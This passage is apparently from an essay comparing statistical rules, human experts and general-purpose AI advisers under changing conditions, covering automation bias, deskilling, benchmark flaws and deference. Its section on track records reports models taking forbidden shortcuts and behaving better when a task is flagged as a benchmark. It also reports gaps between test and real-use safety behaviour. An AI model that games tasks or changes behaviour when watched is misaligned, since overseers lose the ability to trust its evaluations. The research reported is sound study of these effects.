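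The AI's lead nearly disappeared for defendants unfamiliar to it, but people also became less accurate, by about five points. Most of these people presumably had no experience with defendants of any age, so the new cases were probably harder for anyone to predict. With biographies, people did better on the cases unfamiliar to the AI, perhaps because general knowledge about jobs was just as useful on those cases.

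Other participants, who had the AI's help, never did significantly better than the AI alone on unfamiliar cases, although they came closer to its performance than on familiar ones. With defendants, they were less likely to accept a wrong prediction when the case was unfamiliar. But with professions, they agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar cases, where it was less accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) cites a similar result from Chiang and Yin, whose participants relied on a model more on unfamiliar cases, where it performed worse.

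One reason may be that people correct every prediction by a similar amount. *Warnings and Endorsements* reports experiments in which participants adjusted an AI's numerical predictions for a mix of ordinary and unusual cases. Their adjustments for the two kinds were too similar, and their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible answer than those of people who saw only one kind. A message pointing out unusual cases reduced this error by 35%, and adding one for ordinary cases brought the reduction to 49%.

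These messages work by comparing a case's data with the training data, so they can reveal covariate shift but not concept shift, in which the data can look the same as before. Statements of a model's uncertainty can have a similar weakness. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) discusses a popular method that gives doctors a short list of diagnoses with, say, a 90% chance of including the right one. The standard version guarantees that figure only if new patients resemble those used to calibrate it, so the true chance can fall while the list is still labeled 90%.

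### Finding where experts add information

Instead of letting people choose their own exceptions, an institution could look for groups of cases in which their judgment has proved useful. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, search for groups of cases that look alike to every algorithm in a given set. Formally, a group qualifies if no algorithm's predictions have more than a negligible covariance with the outcome inside it. If an expert's predictions do vary with the outcome there, the expert knows something the algorithms have missed. Alur and colleagues prove that adding the expert's prediction then reduces the mean squared error by at least

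4 × (covariance of the expert's prediction with the outcome)²

apart from a small term for how imperfectly the cases match. Suppose that half of the patients in such a group have a disease, and a doctor says "yes" to 70% of those who have it and 30% of those who do not. An algorithm that cannot tell them apart can do no better than give everyone a 50% chance, for a mean squared error of .25. The covariance is .10, so the doctor's opinion should reduce the error by .04. It does exactly that: predicting 70% after a "yes" and 30% after a "no" gives an error of .21.

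In a test of the method on 500 chest X-rays, eight algorithms and three radiologists were about equally accurate overall at detecting partly or fully collapsed lungs. But in the 148 cases (nearly 30%) where all eight algorithms classified the lung as collapsed, the radiologists could identify some patients for whom this was wrong.

The published percentages imply that 106 of those 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. On those counts, if the first radiologist had been allowed to overrule the algorithms, she or he would have corrected 18 errors and introduced 17. The second would have corrected 20 and introduced 29, and the third 8 and 7. So even in the group where radiologists had been shown to know something extra, letting any one of them overrule the algorithms would have added at most one correct answer. Their opinions were more useful for adjusting a probability than as a final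 yes or no. The correct answers were also set by a majority vote of five other radiologists, which could favor radiologists if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Alur and colleagues say their method assumes that the data distribution stays the same. Finding the groups requires past cases with known outcomes, and after a change the expert may have an advantage on different cases. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested this with forecasting questions and other data, by learning how to combine human and AI predictions on some topics and applying the result to a new one. The combination lost accuracy on some topics but not others, and it was hard to predict which.

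### Why novelty does not automatically favor people

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives a reason to doubt that people must do better than rules in new situations just because they can think about them. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment and Klein had studied the successes of firefighters and nurses, but they agreed that expert intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had long practice in it with good feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

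A change in conditions can undermine both, because feedback from the new environment takes time to gather and one person may get very little. When the predictive value of the veterans' risk score dropped, it made about four fewer correct flags in every 100. A clinician with 100 flagged patients could easily see a difference that size by chance, so the drop would have been nearly impossible to notice from one caseload. The health system could measure it because it had millions of records.

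Klein's work also provides the best argument on the other side. In his best-known example, a fire commander ordered his crew out of a house because the fire was too hot and too quiet for the small kitchen blaze it seemed to be. The floor then collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The commander had not predicted this, but had noticed that the fire did not behave as he expected. An expert may therefore be able to tell that a rule does not fit a case without having a better prediction. But the commander had seen many fires and this one was visibly odd, whereas a slow fall in reoffending does not make any individual prisoner look odd.

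Experts have done poorly at political forecasting, where the environment is irregular and feedback is slow. Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). As a group, they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends. Like the one-number flu forecast, those rules used fresh data, so their success is evidence for rules that are kept current, but not much evidence about a formula that nobody has updated for ten years. Some people do forecast consistently better than others. Angelova and colleagues cite research on a later forecasting tournament in which the best participants stood out for their ability to separate signals from noise, as the best bail judges did.

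People have the clearest advantage over a rule when they learn of a change directly, as a judge does when a new law passes. If they have to infer the change from cases and outcomes, they lack evidence just as the people who maintain the rule do, and they usually see fewer cases.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. It affects professionals as well as the car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' experiment, who accepted 61% of the wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

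People can rely on an AI too little and still check it less carefully when it is confident. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgment, but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. If a system stays confident after conditions change, people may look least closely at the errors it makes with the most confidence. Warnings can help to some extent. In the medical-task experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), telling people about possible AI errors made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias.

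Automation bias can improve results as long as the rule works. Suppose the doctor in the 1,000-case example comes to trust the rule more and overrides it half as often, rejecting 20% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Before the change, the overrides reduce the number of correct answers by 40 instead of 80. After the change, they add 20 instead of 40. A hospital that evaluated the doctor only before the change would measure the improvement but not the later loss.

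Loss of skill has a different effect, because it makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the doctor still overrides 20% of right answers but now overrides only 20% of wrong ones, the overrides reduce the number of correct answers by 120 before the change and by 40 after it, so they no longer provide any protection when the rule fails.

The best-known measurement of this effect comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), a study of four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. It covered only colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study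 was observational, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

The hotline screeners in Allegheny County had learned to read the raw records before the score existed, and they had not had time to lose that skill. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would catch the score's errors as well as these screeners did.

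## General-purpose AI models measured against Meehl's conditions

A general-purpose AI adviser is a large language model, or a similar system, that people consult on many kinds of decisions, although nobody built or validated it for any one of them. The same model will answer questions about a skin rash, a parole application or next month's sales. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. They then train it further, using people's ratings of its answers and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

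The rules in Meehl's studies did much less than general-purpose AI models do. Goldberg's rule for telling psychosis from neurosis combined five test scores the same way every time to choose between two answers. It was right for 70% of new patients. How far the evidence for such rules applies to a language model depends on which of these features the model shares.

### The same answer to the same data

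A language model's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay the same from one question to the next, so in that sense it follows a fixed procedure. But most models choose each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, point out that this variation may prevent researchers from specifying exactly what a clinical trial is testing.

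Random variation is fairly easy to reduce. If a model's risk estimates for one patient have a standard deviation of .10, the variation adds .01 to its excess Brier loss. Asking four times and averaging the answers cuts this to .0025 if the answers vary independently. Some models also have a setting that makes them choose the most likely word every time.

Differences in wording are harder to deal with. An equation receives a patient's age as a number, but a language model receives text, and two nurses may describe the same patient differently. In Meehl's terms, the nurses have supplied the same data, so a mechanical rule would have to return the same prediction for both.

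Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of consistency in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into families of four closely related prompts. They gave the exam to 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When passing a family required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and related prompts, the same five models averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. They passed every family when one success in four tries was enough, so they were capable of passing but not reliable. The gap between the lenient and strict standards was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models and 80.1 for the least consistent.

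Models fail less often at ordinary tasks than on the exam, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong. Pictures also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an adviser that works only with text would probably be more consistent. Clinicians also reach different conclusions from the same file. The best models may well be more consistent than a person, but they are not yet as consistent as a formula.

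### Actuarial rule or copy of many judges

In their 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl required an actuarial method to be automatic and to rest on empirically established relations between data and outcomes. They noted that a computer can automate clinical judgment without being actuarial. For instance, a programmer could have it print "dependency traits" whenever a certain test response appeared, because a clinician would write the same thing. The program would be perfectly consistent, but nobody would have checked whether people who give that response are dependent.

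A language model resembles an actuarial rule in that its weights come from a vast number of past examples, and Recht treats AI as the current name for statistical prediction from past rates. But in the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text from the text before it. A model trained on case notes learns what doctors tend to write about a certain kind of patient, which may differ from what happens to those patients.

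On that reading, the model resembles the equations Goldberg fitted to psychologists' ratings, except that it imitates thousands of people at once. It should be more consistent than any one of them and average out their individual mistakes, but keep the mistakes they share. For example, a model that perfectly reproduced the severity ratings of Einhorn's pathologists would predict survival as poorly as those ratings did.

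A model can do more than copy, because its training text also includes research, including some of the formulas that did well against clinicians. It can work out a patient's Wells score for a blood clot in the lungs from a written description. If it adds up the points correctly, the evidence on the Wells score applies to its answer. If it then raises or lowers the estimate because of something else in the notes, it has overridden the rule, and that evidence no longer applies. Training on checkable problems does tie a model's answers to outcomes, but those outcomes are mostly correct solutions and working programs, rather than events such as whether a prisoner reoffended.

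A parole board could make a model's answers actuarial for one task by counting what happened after each answer. Burgess's parole score produced such a table. Recht reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. The board could have a model sort 1,000 past prisoners into five risk groups, using only what was in their files before release, and then calculate the reoffending rate in each group. It would not need to know how the model arrived at its answers. Wittman's scale for schizophrenia patients was similar in that several of its items were psychiatrists' interpretations. Like any actuarial table, the board's would depend on stationarity, and it would not be evidence about the same model's advice on bail or medicine.

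Whether a language model is actuarial for a task depends on whether somebody has linked its answers to outcomes on that task. If nobody has, the model is closer to the automated clinician described in 1989.

### Open questions and uncertain scores

Meehl's comparison requires a short list of possible outcomes. Recht's derivation depends on an outcome rate, and a request like "What should I do about my father's care?" has no such rate. Somebody has to decide whether the advice was good, and reasonable people may disagree. Many of the questions people bring to an AI adviser are open-ended like this, and Meehl left such questions to clinicians.

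Even on questions with a right answer, a general-purpose model has no single accuracy rate, because its accuracy varies by task. Goldberg's 70% applied to one task, and nobody would have used it to judge predictions about parole. A language model's success on hard problems doesn't guarantee success on easier ones. Kelly and colleagues show that models that perform at gold-medal level in a world programming final can still miscount coffee mugs.

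A published score can also be wrong because the answer key is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a widely used expert-level test, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly could be marked wrong on as many as 16. Goldberg's study had a similar weakness, since hospital diagnoses can be wrong, but it scored the psychologists and the rule against the same diagnoses.

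### What older rules could not do

A language model can fail some of Meehl's conditions without being worse than an actuarial rule, because it has abilities the older rules lacked. Most obviously, it can use facts nobody has coded. In 1954, a clinician might have had to watch a patient's behavior and rate it before a formula could use that information. Recht notes that language models can now process detailed electronic health records, and that the range of machine-readable data keeps growing.

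This also makes broken-leg cases less of a problem. A model that receives the professor's record of cinema visits and his doctor's note about the fracture does not need a rule written for broken legs. But clinicians, who could also notice exceptions, tended to see too many. A model trained on clinicians' writing could easily do the same. Researchers could find out by testing a model's overrides in the same way as a clinician's.

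A model with a search tool can also look up current information. On the day New York's bail reform passed, such a model could have found the text of the law, while a formula fitted to earlier cases would have stayed the same until someone revised it.

Finally, an AI model can use theory to predict the effect of a change before there are any outcomes to learn from. Suppose a risk score gives a group of patients a 30% chance of readmission. A model finds that the hospital has just started a home-care program and that similar programs elsewhere halved readmissions, so it predicts 15%. If the program works as well here, the model's Brier score will be better than the risk score's by .0225. If the program does nothing, the model's score will be worse by the same amount. The model does better only if the true rate is below 22.5%, meaning the program achieves more than half the predicted effect.

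### Models and physicians on the same questions

Most direct comparisons between language models and professionals come from medicine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of clinicians working with and without a model. A search up to June 2025 found ten peer-reviewed studies that qualified, but only two had results on diagnostic accuracy that could be pooled. In those two, clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as those without one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the model helped or hurt.

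Two other studies used broader scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions. Clinicians with a model scored 4.9 points higher out of 100, a statistically significant difference, but the reviewers' prediction interval for a new setting ran from 32 points worse to 41 points better. Clinicians did not work faster on average. Documentation quality improved, but Wang and colleagues conclude that factual error rates of about 26% to 36% undermined the improvement. In the studies that also tested a model alone, adding a clinician did not always improve the results.

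How well models perform alone depends heavily on the task. *Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging* compared how accurately physicians and several language models judged the spread of a cancer from whole-body scans. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Question | Physicians | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Has it reached lymph nodes in the chest? | 76 | 57 |
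| Has it reached lymph nodes in the abdomen? | 85 | 68 |
| What is the stage of lymph-node spread? | 60 | 41 |
| Has it spread to distant parts of the body? | 80 | 77 |

The physicians' lead was statistically significant on the first three questions. But on written questions about breast cancer, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists’ Support* found no significant difference between physicians and any of nine older models. This contrast fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that models make most of their elementary mistakes with pictures, although newer models may have narrowed the gap on scans.

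In a larger experiment, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians use a model's advice. They built CORA, a system in which a language model searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and attaches its sources to each answer. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and could change their own. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the gain may come from having a second look at the questions, since every physician answered alone first.

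The published counts imply that CORA's answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians therefore did better with the advice than without it, but worse than if they had always followed it, like the psychologists who saw the answers of Goldberg's rule. The physicians were right in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, and wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right. At those rates, they would be right more often than CORA if its accuracy fell below about 76%.

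Whether it would protect them in practice depends on how they decide when to disagree. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the sources | Wrong at first, adopted CORA's right answer | Right at first, kept own answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
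| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking the sources was sensible, because CORA was right more often when its sources seemed to support its answer. But when a wrong answer came with a convincing source, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, but this may be a particular risk after conditions change, because an outdated guideline will still appear to support an answer that is no longer correct.

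### Cases the model cannot have seen

The questions in that experiment came from published collections, so some may have been in the model's training data. Chanda and colleagues therefore also tested CORA, without physicians, on questions drawn from case reports published in 2025 or later, after the training cutoff of every model they used. The table shows how much the search tool added on the older questions and how the models performed on the new ones.

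| Model | Gain from search, older questions | New cases, model alone | New cases, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3 points | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.8 | 55.1% | 65.0% |
| Llama 4 | 1.4 | 51.3% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.9 | 46.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 8.6 | 37.5% | 60.2% |

Searching helped every model more on the new cases than on the older ones, which supports the idea that current information can make up for dated training. GPT-5 on its own scored 92.7% on the older questions, but its lower score on the new ones does not measure how much it had memorized, because the new questions required a written answer instead of a choice from a list, and doctors tend to publish reports of unusual cases. The results also cover only the 437 of 998 questions for which CORA classified the material it found as sufficient. The new cases involved known diseases, so the test provides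 little evidence about concept shift.

Forecasting tests come closer to Meehl's problem. Researchers ask a model for the probability of an event that has not happened yet, wait for the result, and compare the model's Brier score with those of human forecasters and a simple base-rate rule. The answer cannot have been in the training data, and any recent change in the world affects the outcome. A quicker version uses events that took place after the model's training but before the test, though a model that can search the web may find the answer in an article written afterwards. Both versions measure skill at the kind of event tested, so a good record on elections and interest rates would not establish how well a model predicts which prisoners will reoffend.

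Other researchers alter familiar situations to see whether models and people adjust. *FlowBench* (2026) tests them on the positions of objects in a scene after something has moved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category on real scenes, but people beat all the standard models on simulated scenes. These comparisons are only indicative, because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

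The people answered 84% of questions correctly when the movement left the answer unchanged, but only 68.5% when it changed the answer. When the question was which object was closer and the answer had changed, they scored 54%, and every mistake was the answer that had been correct before the movement. A spatial puzzle is very different from a bail hearing, but these people often answered as if nothing had moved, even though they had been told that something had.

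Ordinary people also used to do better than models on trick questions. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 such questions, nine people averaged 83.7%. The benchmark's website once stated that this was better than every model tested, including a version of Claude Fable at 81.9%, but that statement has since been crossed out. An argument for human judgment that relies on models failing at unfamiliar puzzles is therefore likely to become outdated quickly.

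### Why a proof needs no track record

The clearest successes on new problems come from mathematics. Kelly and colleagues cite two results from 2026. One is formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a reported formalization, in the formal language Lean 4, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody had published these results before, so they could not have been in the models' training text. This is strong evidence that a language model can do more than repeat what experts have already written.

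Accepting such a result requires no trust in the model. In Lean, the author writes out every step in a formal language, and a program checks that each one follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the proof passes, its author's track record doesn't matter. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof.

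Unreliability also matters less when a checker is available. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of ten. In 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − .9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, and the checker will identify the correct proof. A patient who asks 50 times whether to have an operation gets 50 opinions and no way to identify the correct one. A model that succeeds only occasionally can therefore be useful in mathematics, but its usefulness for most advice about people depends on how often it is right.

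Mathematical problems are also more stable than human populations. A theorem may be unlike anything in the training data, but the rules of proof do not change. The chance that a prisoner will reoffend depends on things like current policing and the local job market, which can change and cannot be derived from axioms. It may take three years to learn whether the prisoner reoffends, and the result shows only what happened under the parole board's decision. Some parts of advice about people can be checked immediately, such as the arithmetic in a drug dose or whether a cited law exists, but predictions usually cannot, so a track record is the main reason to believe them.

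### When a past score describes a different adviser

A track record is useful only if it belongs to the adviser people are now using. The veterans' risk score went out of date because the world changed while the formula stayed fixed. A language model's track record can also go out of date because the model itself changes. A provider may replace the model behind an unchanged product name, or alter its standing instructions or search tool, without users knowing. Fosset and colleagues point out that a randomized trial often takes so long that the model is outdated by the time the results appear. Guidelines for trial protocols call for researchers to record the version they tested. Readers can then see whether it differs from the current version, but the results still apply to the one tested. All the models in the physician studies above have successors.

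New versions of a model can behave differently on the same test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher peralice, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 took a forbidden shortcut in 57% of attempts at one task, while Fable 5.2 did so in 34%. This was an improvement, but anyone relying on the older figure would have been wrong about the newer model. Even when the average stays the same, individual answers can change, as many prisoners' risk categories did when consultants refitted PATTERN.

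A score can also mislead because the test items were in the training data. If 30% of the questions were, and a model gets 98% of those right and 70% of the others, it will score about 78%, but a user with new questions should expect 70%. To avoid this, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 158 non-public hospital records in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, and Kelly and colleagues wrote new prompts and released only about a fifth of them. Questions based on recent publications work only for a while, because the 2025 case reports that were new to GPT-5 may be in a later model's training data.

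The third difficulty, which actuarial rules never raised, is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently because of it. Goldberg's formula gave the same result for a profile whether it came from a researcher or from a ward. In peralice's experiment, adding one sentence that identified the task as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed. The UK's AI Security Institute reports more generally in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

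Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but a correct description of the test's purpose substantially improved its results and an incorrect one substantially worsened them. These studies measured whether models stay within limits, not whether their predictions are accurate, so the size of any effect on medical or legal advice is unknown. Still, a test score can be too low as well as too high, and a user can correct for the difference only by comparing the model's answers with outcomes in ordinary use.

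## The argument from the record of rules to deference to AI

The argument for deferring to an AI adviser often starts from the evidence that statistical rules beat expert judgment. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. On almost every task that researchers have compared, rules predicted as well as experts or better.
2. An AI adviser predicts at least as well as such rules.
3. The decision at hand resembles the tasks in those comparisons.
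4. The person making the decision should therefore adopt the AI's answer and not override it.

The first premise is largely true, although many of the comparisons were ties and doctors often did about as well as the rules at diagnosis. The second and third are much harder to establish for a general-purpose model. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that someone who weighs the AI's answer against their own judgment will do worse than someone who adopts it.

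### The case as its defenders make it

Meehl ended his 1954 book with a clinician who looks at a case and says that this one is different. Meehl replies, in a passage Recht quotes, that we should count how often the clinician is right when making such claims. If that record is worse than the actuarial table's, we should ignore the clinician. Meehl therefore concludes that "always the actuary will have the final word."

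Meehl's reply also applies to an AI model that flags a case as unusual or assigns especially high confidence to its answer. If nobody has counted how often the model is right when it does this, Meehl's closing passage gives us no reason to believe it.

In *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout (2002) turned Meehl's finding into a "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling", which holds that statistical rules are at least as reliable as human experts, and typically more so, when both use the same evidence. They think people resist this because of a puzzle that the philosopher Charles Peirce raised in 1878. He asked why it should matter that 99 of 100 cards are red when the next card is either red or not. Critics of statistical rules often admit that the rule will do better in the long run, but still trust their own judgment on the case in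 front of them. Bishop and Trout attribute this to overconfidence. Their answer is persuasive as long as new cases come from the same population as the past ones.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein put more weight on consistency in their 2021 book *Noise*. They define noise as unwanted variation between judgments that should agree, as when two judges give very different sentences for the same crime. They argue that even a simple rule has an advantage over people because it is free of noise. But they don't propose replacing human judgment everywhere, and much of the book is about making it more consistent, for instance by having people reach their own conclusions before discussing a case.

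Some current writers extend the argument to modern AI. In *The Holistic Judgment Conceit*, the blogger Cremieux argues that people should leave holistic judgment, which combines many kinds of information about a person, to machines. In one example, recruiters and two machine-learning models predicted how well job candidates would perform. On candidates outside their training data, both models did better than the recruiters, who did little better than a coin flip.

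### Two different generalizations

In their 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl generalized beyond the tasks that researchers had studied. They treated the existing studies as a sample of the judgments people make about human behavior. They thought an actuarial procedure developed for a particular task, such as predicting academic success at one's own institution, would very likely do at least as well as the experts there. Grove's later collection supports their view, since the rule won or roughly tied in 128 of 136 studies (94%).

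That 94% is a success rate for procedures tested on the task they were meant for. To justify deferring to a general-purpose adviser, we usually have to assume that a procedure which did well on some tasks will also match or beat the experts on a task for which nobody has developed or validated it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl did not infer this, and their evidence could not have supported it.

Even two versions of the same score can differ in whether they beat experts. Dawes and colleagues mention APACHE-II, a score for intensive-care patients, which predicted less accurately than a doctor who had examined them. A later version, APACHE-III, did better than doctors at predicting who would survive to leave the hospital. A hospital could not have known from the general record of rules how either version would compare with doctors.

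At the University of Oregon, Dawes found that a formula based on grades and test scores could have screened out 55% of the graduate applicants whom the psychology department's admissions committee rejected, without losing anyone it accepted. Before relying on the formula, he tested it on the next year's applicants. He told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who passed the screen, but secretly included some who had failed it and seemed to have other strengths. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of those applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. The test didn't measure success in graduate school, but it showed that a year later the formula could still screen out applicants the committee would reject.

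Cremieux's hiring example supports only the generalization about purpose-built procedures, because developers trained both models to predict candidates' performance. It provides little evidence about what would happen if a recruiter pasted a résumé into a chatbot and asked whether to hire the person.

A general-purpose model given a few thousand past cases with outcomes could write code to fit a rule for the task and test the rule on cases it had set aside. The 1989 inference would then apply to that rule, but still not to the model's own assessment of a new case.

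### Where stationarity enters

Both generalizations depend on stationarity. A purpose-built rule has to stay accurate from when its developers collected the data until someone uses it. An adviser tested on other tasks has to stay accurate over time too, and its accuracy must also carry over to the new task.

An invented example shows how the losses add up. Suppose an AI adviser is right in 85% of cases on the tasks where researchers have tested it. On a different task, doctors are right in 75% of cases, and a rule built for that task is right in 85%. The adviser's accuracy is 6 percentage points lower on the doctors' task than on its tested tasks. Conditions then change, and accuracy falls by 8 points for both the adviser and the rule, and by 3 points for the doctors.

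| | Before the move | After the move | After conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adviser tested on other tasks | 85% | 79% | 71% |
| Rule built for this task | 85% | 85% | 77% |
| Doctors | 75% | 75% | 72% |

After the change, the rule still beats the doctors, but the adviser doesn't. Either loss alone would have left the adviser ahead of the doctors or about level with them. Someone who knew only the 85% and the 75% would have expected the adviser to beat the doctors easily.

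The hospital could also measure the rule's decline by comparing later results with the 85% figure for this task. It has no such baseline for the adviser. If the adviser is right in 71% of cases, the hospital can't tell whether conditions have changed or the adviser was never much better than that.

The third premise is that the decision resembles the tested tasks. Tasks with the same subject matter can differ in how the data relate to the outcome, though people often judge resemblance by subject matter. In Chicago, models built on the older generation predicted far too many arrests for the younger one, even though both had the same recorded risk factors.

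### From a better record to full deference

Suppose all three premises are true and the adviser is more accurate than the person on this task. Should the person then ignore their own judgment? Philosophers have debated this question about human experts, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies the debate to AI systems that are reliable enough to count as authorities. The strictest position, which Lange calls AI Preemptionism, is that the system's answer should replace the user's own reasons instead of being added to them. The main argument for it, the track-record argument, is that if an authority is reliably more accurate than you are, mixing in your own opinion risks making the result worse.

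Whether mixing makes the result worse depends on how much the two sets of errors overlap. Suppose an AI's estimates of patients' risk typically miss by 10 percentage points and a doctor's by 15, and neither tends to be too high or too low. If their errors are unrelated, a simple average of the two estimates typically misses by only 9.0 points, because the errors partly cancel. The best mixture gives the doctor 31% of the weight and typically misses by 8.3 points.

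If the errors have a correlation above .25, the simple average is worse than the AI alone. The doctor's estimate deserves no weight at all only once the correlation reaches

AI's typical error / doctor's typical error

which here is 10/15, or .67. A model that learned from doctors' writing may share many of their mistakes, so a high correlation is quite possible. But a better track record does not establish it. The correlation can also change, for instance if the doctor hears about a new treatment that the AI doesn't know about.

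Dawes and colleagues cite a business study by Blattberg and Hoch, in which managers had information that the statistical models lacked. Blattberg and Hoch recommended "50% model and 50% manager". This fixed formula is very different from letting managers decide case by case when to follow the model.

People often do badly when they make that choice themselves. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people which of several baseball players had won an annual award, and told them that the player whose team finished highest in the standings had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Both groups would have done better if they had always followed it. But this rule, like Goldberg's, was still as accurate as the participants had been told.

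Lange rejects AI Preemptionism for three reasons. An AI may not have considered everything the user knows, but its general success can make users assume it has. Users may also find it hard to notice when an AI has become unreliable, because it does not hesitate or show doubt as a person might. Finally, a doctor who adopts an unexplained answer gives up their own medical reasons without getting others. This last objection is weaker for models that explain their answers, although an explanation is useful only if it helps the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones.

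Lange's alternative is that users should normally defer to a proven system, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has relevant evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange concludes that few current AI systems easily qualify for this kind of deference, although some narrow medical-imaging systems come close.

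The first exception limits an AI's authority to tested domains, so its scope depends on how narrowly we define a domain. A system may be validated for predicting hospital readmission but not for predicting readmission since the home-care program began. Lange borrows a definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger, under which someone is an authority for a particular person, in a particular domain and at a particular time. On that definition, a system can lose its authority because the world has changed, even if the subject of the question is the same.

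The exception for evidence the system did not consider is riskier. It covers genuine broken-leg cases, but also the mistaken exceptions clinicians made when they overrode accurate rules. An institution that adopted Lange's policy would still have to count how often its staff's exceptions were right.

### The reply that people are untested too

Defenders of rules have a good answer to the objection that a rule may fail in a new population. In *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules* (2005), Bishop and Trout consider the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a scale with 12 weighted items. Researchers developed it mainly on violent psychiatric patients in Canada, and it also worked on other groups, including criminals in the United States. They imagine someone who must predict violence among offenders in India, where as far as they knew nobody had tested the scale, and who has no time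 to test it.

Bishop and Trout argue that the person should still use the scale. It may well be less accurate in India than in Canada, but the choice depends on whether it is more accurate in India than unaided judgment, which is also untested there. They see no basis for the common assumption that people's own judgment will adapt to a new setting and a rule will not, and they think the best bet is the method that did better in similar situations.

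Recht quotes a related point that the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill made in 1952. Some doctors objected to medical statistics, arguing that every patient is unique. Hill answered that if this were true, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be useless too.

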